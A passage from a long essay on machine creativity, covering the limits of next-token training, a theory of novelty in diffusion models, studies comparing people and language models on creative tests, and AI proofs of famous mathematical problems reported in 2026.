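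Dolan adds that the analysis assumes simple ways of choosing tokens and leaves out variations in prompting and human editing. The formula therefore sets no limit on language models, let alone on systems that use them. The AI proofs of famous problems in 2026 are also hard to describe as amateur work. Language models may well tend to write predictable prose, but we have to test them to find out.

### What a checker adds

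Cropley's formula is least suited to systems that produce many answers and use a checker to keep only the good ones. A model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right idea on each attempt, as in the earlier example, has a 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 99.3 per cent, of finding it at least once in 50,000 independent attempts. About 7,000 attempts give an even chance. The answer the checker keeps is correct, even though it was very improbable on any single attempt.

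The attempts have to be independent, though, and an average success rate can hide differences between problems. Suppose the model has a one in 5,000 chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is still one in 10,000, but with 50,000 attempts at each problem it would solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second.

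The checker also has to be very reliable. In 50,000 attempts, the model produces about five right answers. If the checker accepts one in a thousand wrong answers, it accepts about fifty of them, so more than nine in ten of the answers it accepts are wrong. Lean is reliable enough for this when the statement to be proved is written correctly, but a panel of readers looking for one great poem among 50,000 probably is not.

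Ideas that take many steps are harder still. If a solution needs twenty right choices and the model has a one in ten chance of making each, it needs about 10²⁰ attempts to get all twenty right at once. If the checker could confirm each choice as the model made it, the model would need only about 200 tries in total. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it brings the proof closer to completion, so a system also needs a way to judge its progress, such as the value network AlphaGo used for Go.

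Engineers can also train the model on its successes. If this raised its chance of success per attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 100, it would need about 500 attempts instead of 50,000. The model would then learn from its own discoveries as well as from human text, which weakens the claim that past human writing determines what it can do.

### What next-token training misses

The usual way of training a language model has a weakness, although no formula caps the model's creativity. In this method, called next-token training, the model learns to predict each token of a text from the correct tokens before it. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, studied how this affects a model's originality. Judging how original a model's poem is can be hard when the model was trained on most of the internet, so they used toy tasks in which a program can check exactly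 what is new.

One task imitates jokes like "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever invents the joke probably has to think of it first and work back to the shoes and the spies. In the toy version, a hidden network links parents to their children. Each training example lists two children followed by the parent they share, and the model must produce new examples. Its score is the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. If 60 of its 100 outputs were valid, but 40 of those copied training examples and 5 more repeated earlier outputs, it would score 15 per cent.

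The efficient way to do this is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. If there are 100 parents with 50 children each, the model needs to learn only 5,000 links. But next-token training doesn't push the model to choose the parent first. The parent comes after both children in the sequence, so the model can predict it by working out which parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The model then has to learn directly which child can follow which. There are about 100 × 50², or 250,000, such pairs, fifty times the number of links.

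They compared this with methods that make a model predict many tokens together, without showing it the correct earlier ones. In a model with two billion parameters, one such method raised the score nearly fivefold on this task and on a related one, finding three items all linked to each other. Most of the difference arose because the models trained on one token at a time kept repeating their training examples. Smaller models gained little or nothing from that method, but diffusion, which starts with a blank sequence and fills it in over several rounds, improved their scores up to fivefold.

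Putting the parent first in every example could fix the problem for the sibling task, but not for every task. In one task, the model lists the links of a closed loop in scrambled order, such as 3→1, 2→3, 1→2. No link is a natural starting point, so the model has to plan the whole loop before it writes anything.

This is a practical limit of a training method. Nagarajan and colleagues say that next-token training is an inefficient way to learn these tasks, and they expect the gap to shrink with more data. They also tested only a modest kind of novelty, making new examples of a pattern the model already knows. Training large versions of GPT-2, an older model, on many tokens at once made their news summaries only slightly more varied.

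Their results do not cover models that are also trained by trial and error with rewards, as most current language models are. Such training can reward a finished joke as a whole, which would encourage planning the punchline. Nagarajan and colleagues are not sure this would be enough, because a model that has to spell out its thoughts might need to try every candidate in turn, which is impossible when there are too many. This worry is serious if the model learns nothing until it has a complete answer, but less so if it can identify promising candidates early.

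Nagarajan and colleagues also put a random, meaningless string in front of each training example, and later gave the model new random strings. The model then produced varied and original answers even when it always chose its most probable next token. Cropley's formula does not predict this, because on Cropley's account the most probable token is always the least novel. Nagarajan and colleagues do not yet know why the random strings work so well.

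### New pictures from old patches

Engineers train an image diffusion model by adding noise to pictures and teaching a network to remove it. The trained network can then gradually turn pure noise into a picture. But a network that learned this task perfectly from a finite set of pictures would never make a new one. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. At each stage, the perfect network estimates which training picture the noisy image came from and moves the image towards it. That picture then looks even more likely at the next stage, so the image moves towards it faster until it becomes an exact copy.

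Real models do make new pictures, so they must be failing at the task in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks and found that two features of their design are enough to explain the new pictures. Each pixel changes according to a small patch of the image around it, and the network applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. One part of the image can therefore move towards a patch from one training picture while a distant part moves towards a patch from another, which produces a mosaic of patches that fit together locally.

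Their simplest example has only two training pictures, one entirely black and one entirely white. A perfect network could produce only those two. A network that looks at patches of three pixels by three can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the same colour as most of the patch around it. This rule excludes a single black pixel on white and stripes one pixel wide, but it allows stripes two or more pixels wide. Vertical stripes alone give more than 4.8 million allowed patterns in a picture 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up.

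Kamb and Ganguli turned this idea into equations and used them to predict the images trained networks would produce from the same starting noise. On four standard collections of small images, the median r² (where 1 is a perfect match) was about 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each. The equations also predicted some of the mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. These mistakes can occur because, in the late stages, each pixel responds only to others a few pixels away, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are already.

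The common argument that a model trained to reproduce its data can only reproduce its data is correct for a perfect diffusion model trained on a finite set of pictures. Actual networks produce original pictures because they deviate from this ideal. They combine patches of pixels, which is a good example of Boden's combinational creativity, though a humble one because the patches are not ideas.

The same theory implies a limit on networks of this design. Each pixel of a finished picture takes its colour from the centre of some training patch. A purely local network trained on the black picture and the white one can therefore make millions of patterns, but none with a grey pixel. Adding a grey picture to the training data would remove that limit, and changing the design can remove others. Many image models also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Kamb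 and Ganguli's equations predicted the output of one such model less well, with a typical agreement of 0.77. In many cases the model seemed to start from a similar mosaic and form a recognisable object from it, a step the theory cannot yet explain.

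## People and language models compared on creative tasks, 2023 to 2026

No theorem limits how creative trained models can be, but they could still be less creative than people in practice. Since 2023, researchers have looked for a gap by giving language models the creativity tests that psychologists give people, and by asking readers to compare stories and research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model produced them.

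### Ten unrelated words

In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Jay Olson, the psychologist who developed the test, says in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that a very creative person might choose words like "galaxy", "velvet" and "hurricane", while an average person might pick "cat", "dog" and "hamster".

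A program does the scoring. It represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which other words occur near it in a huge collection of text, and treats each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. If θ is the angle between two arrows, the distance between the words is

100 × (1 − cos θ).

If the cosine were 0.8 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.1 for "cat" and "thimble", the distances would be 20 and 90. The score is the average distance across all 21 pairs of the first seven valid words. Most people score between 50 and 100.

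*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with a range of models, each of which took the test 500 times. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's GeminiPro roughly matched that average. But no model's average score reached the average of the top half of people.

If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is higher than about 79 per cent of all human scores, and the average of the top tenth is higher than about 96 per cent. With its randomness turned up, GPT-4 beat 72 per cent of human scores, which put it well above the overall average but below the average of the top half. The comparison favours people, because it sets the best human lists against the average of all a model's lists.

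The newest of these models came out in June 2025, about eighteen months ago, and GPT-4 is more than three and a half years old. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models, including the more recent GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tended to score higher, but the gains shrank as the models grew, and the same happened when the models wrote film plots. Zhuo and colleagues had to guess the sizes of the commercial models, and even the newest models they tested are no longer the strongest available.

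The model's settings also matter. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 beat 96 per cent of people when it always chose its most probable next token. With this setting, the model should give the same list of words every time, so the result may reflect one good list more than GPT-4's general ability.

### Random words do better

A more serious problem is that the test gives higher scores to words that are further apart, useful or not. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) made lists of nouns picked at random from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and scored them with a newer measure of distance. The random lists scored higher than every family of models they tested.

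Picking words at random takes no creativity. The test can still be informative about people, because they have to think of the words themselves, and those who think of unrelated words tend to do well on other creative tasks. The same connection may not hold for a machine, which might score well or badly for different reasons.

Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word. The ten nouns must still differ from each other, but each must also relate to the cue. For "unity", one model's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Here, smaller models often did best, while more advanced ones gave words that were closer to the cue and less varied. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to give suitable answers makes their answers less adventurous, in which case the low scores partly reflect what developers have chosen to reward.

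Another common test asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object, such as a fork or a book. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, gave the test to 14 models in early 2025, and each did better on average than the average person. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, had found the same for GPT-4 against 151 people, even after allowing for how many answers each gave. Someone who accepted Roli and colleagues' argument about screwdrivers might have expected programs to do badly on this test, but Roli and colleagues could reply that the training text contains many lists of uses for forks.

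Only 0.28 per cent of the models' answers would have ranked in the top tenth of human answers. Haase and colleagues also found no improvement in the models over the previous 18 to 24 months. They noticed that the same model, given the same request, could produce anything from a dull answer to an original one, so a study that asks only once can easily misjudge it. If the rare good answers turn up at random, anyone who can recognise them can get more by asking more often.

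### Original answers that are all alike

Asking a model more often helps less if its answers repeat each other. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, "ocean" appeared in more than 90 per cent of its word lists. The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent.

Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, found that models from different companies also resemble each other. An earlier version of the paper, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), describes how they tested 22 models and 102 people on naming unrelated words, thinking of unusual uses for objects, and producing a chain of associations in which each word follows from the last. The main comparison used one model from each of seven developers.

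Wenger and Kenett asked models and people for unusual uses of an object, and measured originality by how far each answer was in meaning from that object. Models and people scored nearly the same, averaging 0.711 and 0.696. Wenger and Kenett then measured variety by comparing each respondent's answers with everyone else's, on a scale where 0 means the same and 1 means unrelated. The models' answers were less varied, with an average distance of 0.459 between two models and 0.738 between two people. The other two tests also showed less variety among models.

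Both results can be true at once. Suppose ten people each think of a different use for a brick, and each idea scores 0.70 for originality. Ten models all suggest grinding the brick into pigment, which scores 0.75. The models' average originality is higher, but they have produced only one distinct idea, compared with the people's ten. In Boden's terms, the pigment idea might be new to each model, but at most one of them could have been the first in history to have it.

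Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and promised them $200 for the highest score. Variety rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. The gap between models and people remained when they compared only one-word answers, so similar phrasing does not fully explain it.

People who use a model can produce similar ideas too. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, described in Axios's *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap*, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94 per cent of ideas overlapped with others, and nine participants independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Participants who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most distinct concepts. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but much less varied than people's.

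Comparing many runs of one model with many people is a little unfair. A model starts each conversation with no memory of the others, so running it a hundred times is like asking one person the same question a hundred times and wiping their memory after each answer. Nobody knows how varied that person's answers would be. This objection is weaker when the models come from seven developers, but those models also have things in common. Wenger points out in Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* that they have all learned from the internet and have the same goal. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that developers use similar designs and methods of further training.

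### Can training make them less alike?

Raising a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, adds variety, but according to Neuroscience News's *AI "Creativity" is More Predictable Than Human Thought*, the answers soon turn into gibberish. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still proposed similar solutions, many of them digital gadgets and services.

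Training has worked better. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding a model for a good new idea also makes the model more likely to repeat it. They therefore left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write a "primer", a short text added to the request to steer the answer. They rewarded the second model when its primers led to answers that were good, varied and unlike the answering model's usual ones.

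With primers, about 23 of every 64 answers met all three conditions, compared with about 16 for the better of two methods that trained the answering model directly. The primers also led four commercial models that were not used in the training to give between 4.5 and 10 times as many distinct answers, with no loss of quality.

So at least some of the sameness is a practical limit. However, Albalak and colleagues used programs to judge quality and difference. They also did not compare the primed models with people, so their results do not show whether a group of primed models would be as varied as a group of people.

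### Writing in the style of famous authors

Longer writing is a better test of whether models can make something people value. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They all received the same instructions: twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of what should happen.

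Chakrabarty and colleagues then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passages that the writers and models had to imitate. The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

| Readers | AI passage | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
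| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers | Prompted only | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| General readers | Prompted only | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Trained writers | Trained on the author | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Trained on the author | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The first number in each cell is an odds ratio, and a ratio above 1 favours the AI. The percentage is roughly how often readers chose the AI passage. The ratios make the differences look larger than the percentages do. If readers choose the AI passage 58 per cent of the time, the odds are 58 to 42 for the AI and 42 to 58 for the human writer, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9.

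The trained writers clearly preferred human work when the models had only a prompt. After the models had the extra training, the writers thought the AI passages were much closer to the author's style and slightly better written. General readers already preferred the prompted models' prose, but hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of those passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers.

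Clichés explain part of the change. The prompted models used many of them, and a program for detecting AI text recognised 97 per cent of their passages but only 3 per cent of those from the models trained on one author. The models trained on one author acquired something like the individual point of view that Langland-Hassan found missing, but it was that author's point of view.

This experiment resembles the concerts of EMI's music in the 1990s, because the imitated authors had already invented the styles and the outlines came from passages they had written. In Boden's terms, the models explored spaces that other people had created. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that choosing words, voice and framing still takes original composition. That is true, but it leaves out deciding what to write about and keeping a story going for 300 pages. The human writers may also have been at a disadvantage,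 since they had trained to develop their own voices rather than imitate Rushdie's.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Deciding what to do is a large part of the creative work in research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers for new ideas about how to prompt language models, for example to make them more accurate. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing would not reveal their source. A group of 79 researchers then rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas and slightly less feasible.

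The system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, of which only about 5 per cent were not duplicates. It then chose the best of the remaining 200 or so. This is another case of originality without much variety, although 200 distinct ideas is still a large number.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested the ideas by having people carry them out. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, each of whom spent more than 100 hours on one and wrote a short paper about the results. Other researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. On many measures the earlier ranking reversed, and the human ideas scored higher.

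An idea can look novel because nobody has thought of it, or because experts can see that it would fail and so don't pursue it. Reviewers who only read a proposal may not be able to tell the difference. The 2024 system ranked its ideas without trying them, so it had no way to separate the two kinds either.

Newer systems can test their own ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

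This result reverses the earlier one, but both the AI and the task were different. All ten failures were measurable, so each method had a clear test of whether it worked, much as each of AlphaGo's games ended in a win or a loss. The agents did not have to decide which failures were worth studying. Their results show that AI can find research methods that work better than experts' ideas when someone has already defined success. Models are less reliable at judging untested research proposals.

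### When programs mark the stories

Human readers are slow and expensive, so many studies use programs to score creative writing. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested how well this works. They asked human readers to rate 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models for creativity and ten related qualities, then compared these ratings with seven automatic measures and with scores from a language model acting as a judge.

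The readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference too small to mean much. The AI judge, which was not told who had written the stories, gave every AI story 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. Its marks for how surprising the human stories were had almost no correlation with the readers' marks.

The automatic measures did no better. One, the Creativity Index, had a correlation of only 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Readers also gave slightly lower ratings to less predictable text, although Cropley's formula treats improbability as novelty. A story whose sentences wander from topic to topic is hard to predict, but readers may find it incoherent.

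A high score can also come from ignoring the task. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that, by one automatic measure, people's haikus ranged more widely in meaning than the models'. But haikus are traditionally about nature, and the people had strayed further from that subject. The measure could not show whether a poet had broken this convention for a good reason or forgotten it.

Even accurate scores on creative tasks might not measure a single ability. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks, including stories, mathematics and unusual uses for objects. A model that did well on one kind of task often did not do well on another. The leading commercial models were clearly better than smaller ones at writing and reasoning but had no real advantage at thinking of unusual uses or unrelated words. A poor score at thinking of unrelated words is therefore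 weak evidence about whether a model could find a new proof.

Some of these scores may partly measure a tendency to make things up. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) identified parts of two small models that raised the models' scores for story writing. Suppressing some of those parts made the models more accurate on trivia questions. Training models to be accurate may therefore unintentionally make their stories duller.

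### Low scores and limits

A low score is good evidence that a particular model, with particular settings and instructions, did a task badly. It can refute the claim that the model already matches people at that task. It counts against machines in general only if the weakness persists when the instructions, training and design change, and some of these weaknesses have already disappeared after such changes. When GPT-4o and the two other models had only prompts, trained writers preferred the human prose nearly three times out of four. After GPT-4o received extra training, trained writers slightly preferred its prose. Training it on an author's work and producing a novel's worth of text cost a median of $81.

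A weakness that survived every change so far might still be only a practical limit. The most persistent weakness in these studies is the sameness of the models' output. The usual explanation is that the models learn from similar text in similar ways, and developers can change both the text and the training methods.

The standard for creativity also has to be one that creative people could meet. By definition, nine in ten people fall outside the top tenth on creative tasks, and so would an emulation of an average person's brain. A task that ordinary people do well, and that models keep failing even as their data, training and design all change, would be stronger evidence of a limit in principle. None of these studies varied all three.

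## Famous mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

Between May and December 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. These problems are a harder test of creativity than listing unrelated words, because the best people in the field have tried and failed to solve them. Solutions can also be checked with the proof checker Lean, which is more reliable than a panel of readers.

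### From school contests to open problems

AI improved quickly at mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and 35 in 2025, enough for a gold medal. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and predicted that they would do so at proving theorems by 2030. Mathematicians took this for a joke because he had only two data points, but his prediction now looks too cautious.

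The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions their contributors have never posted online, so the models can't have copied them from the Web. Olympiad problems and many exercises in the training text, by contrast, have known solutions. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the project's second batch of ten problems, which the organisers gave to four AI systems using models that were public on 28 May. For seven of the ten, expert referees judged that at least one system's solution needed minor revisions at most. Each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars in computing.

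In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about pairs of points exactly one unit apart, which had been open for 80 years. A square grid of *n* points with unit spacing has about 2*n* such pairs, and Erdős knew of arrangements that do slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs stays below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is large enough. The disproof means that for some exponent above 1, this bound fails for arbitrarily large *n*.

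De Toffoli and Duede recount that in September OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The announcement started a heated dispute about how much of the work people had done.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three preprints the next day after finding a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with code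 that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and people have to read the rest.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below a given number. For a million, the standard estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how large this error can get. It concerns the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers *s*. The hypothesis says that, apart from some trivial cases, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½.

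Each zero contributes a wave to the error in the count of primes. For primes up to *x*, the size of the wave grows roughly like *x* raised to the real part of the zero. When *x* is a trillion, a zero on the line, where the real part is ½, contributes on the order of a million (before dividing by some smaller factors), while a zero with real part ¾ would contribute a billion. If every zero is on the line, the count stays about as close to the estimate as it can.

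Jarred Sumner had already asked Claude to attack the hypothesis in the summer, and he guided the investigation. Claude failed, but according to Anthropic it produced a new result about the zeta function as a by-product, offered to write it up and recommended that a number theorist check it. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result a major advance on a related question but said the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

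Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which he had used an unreleased version of Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters on Metaculus had still expected a solution around 2035. When a user had asked Claude about the chance of a solution in the next 40 days, its estimate was 0.05 per cent.

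The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. So if it vanishes ten times over at every solution of some equation, that equation has at most ten solutions. Stepanov used repeated zeros in this way to bound the number of solutions. But detecting repeated zeros involves differentiating, and nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers.

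Alpöge says that he and Claude found a substitute by starting from a toy problem. They used a chain of "theta lifts", established operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each link took the place of one repetition. Claude suggested using about √*X* links for primes up to *X*. Alpöge says this one line would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and that there were dozens like it.

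He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that reading the code at an ordinary pace would take more than thirteen working years. Alpöge at first said the written version ran to over 250,000 pages, but three days later he said the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the true length at 60,000 pages, which is still more than anyone is likely to read.

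The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

- The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
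- Every step is valid, according to several checking programs by different people.

Two of the checking programs come with proofs that they can never accept a false proof. Both guarantees assume set theory, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives reason to expect that they would need some assumption beyond the programs' own logic.

### Two results about computation and one about factorising

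On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem dates from the late 1970s and compares how hard it is to calculate two numbers from a square table. If the table has the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 × 20 table, both formulas have about 2.4 billion billion terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result of the year in the field "for now". The better-known conjecture P ≠ NP, on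 which many claims of intractability rest, is still unproved.

Fortnow's caution was sensible, because the next day OpenAI released a proof about how fast computers can multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes about *n*³ operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the best possible value to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that the answer is 9/4. OpenAI had published a method with that exponent in October, and outside researchers had since proved again that it works. OpenAI's November paper proves that no method can do better. For *n* = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes a billion operations and the new one about 5.6 million, while an exponent of 2 would have meant one million.

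On 2 December Google DeepMind said it had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If one allows √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. The class group measures how far a number system is from having unique factorization, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. Radar Digital reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) that a team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

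### How much people contributed

People posed every one of these problems and built the theories that the solutions use. Beyond that, their share varied a lot.

The human contribution was smallest in October, when somebody collected the problems and typed the prompts. We can infer from a single prompt that people did little, but not how much searching the model did before it answered. Pagano's guidance in December was a larger contribution, and Alpöge's was probably larger still. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts OpenAI's single prompts with Alpöge's months of back-and-forth with Claude.

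Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two ideas from the toy problem, and that he found the setting in which to try them on the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His account is the best available evidence of who did what. He works for the company that sells Claude, which could bias him toward crediting it, but mathematicians don't usually play down their own part in a famous proof.

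A sceptic could therefore say that Alpöge had the creative idea and Claude did an enormous amount of technical work. That is hard to reconcile with the √*X* suggestion, which sounds like an idea. But nobody outside the collaboration has yet published an account of it, so the Riemann proof is better evidence of what a mathematician and a machine can do together than of what a machine can do alone. The October results are better evidence of the latter, though the problems were less famous.

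The reported successes may also be a selective sample. Tao complains that AI companies announce their successes and seldom their failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts. Such selective reporting can make luck look like skill. For October the number of attempts is public, and a success rate of about 9 per cent on open research problems would be remarkable over anyone's career. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as saying that one could reasonably have asked whether earlier systems were solving famous problems that happened to be easy for them. The Riemann hypothesis avoids this worry because people had been naming it in advance as the sign to watch for.

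### New, valuable and surprising

The results clearly meet the standard definition of a creative product. No one had proved any of them before. In May and in the matrix multiplication work, the machine also had to find out what was true. Someone trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis already knows what the conclusion should be, but no one had told OpenAI's model that its proof should arrive at 9/4.

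Their value is just as clear, at least by the usual standards of mathematics. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and these now hold without that condition. In Forshaw (2026), *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute says that the institute drew up its prize rules in a "pre-AI era" and has not decided whether to pay.

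Boden also requires a creative idea to be surprising. Most experts already believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true and that VP and VNP were different, so only the proofs could surprise them. The exponent of 9/4 and the failure of Erdős's conjecture contradicted what experts expected. A system that could only repeat the prevailing opinion in its training text would have tried to prove the opposite.

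It is harder to say which of Boden's three kinds of creativity this was. The Riemann proof combines many existing ideas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites by way of Quanta, says that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. It is unclear whether the proof also transforms the subject. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's view that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right definitions and that the proof would be short if they had them. If he is right, the transformation has yet to happen, and the present proof is a very long exploration of the existing conceptual space.

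A proof can settle a famous question without changing how people think. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved in the 1820s that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. His argument was creative, but mathematicians have largely forgotten it. Algebra changed because of the framework Évariste Galois devised a few years later, which explains why some equations have such formulas and others don't.

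### Which claims the results refute

These proofs most clearly contradict David Cropley's claim that AI creativity is capped at an amateur level, since no professional had managed any of them. Van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that AI would impress people only in casual tests has also held up poorly, because First Proof used unpublished problems and expert referees.

The results also refute the idea that a machine can only return what people have put into it. That idea remains true only in the sense in which Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was already in the axioms.

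These results don't affect other claims of a limit, including Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman never denied that programs can make deductions, and a proof is a deduction. Those who think that creating requires curiosity or feeling can still object to the Riemann proof on the same grounds as they did to sonnets.

The 2026 results are also of little help in judging machine creativity in fields where no checker can verify the work, such as writing novels. They extend AI's successes from games to some of the hardest problems in mathematics, where answers can be checked.

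### Does a proof have to explain anything?

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said after the Riemann announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Many mathematicians consider this a serious defect, and some think it means there is no proof.

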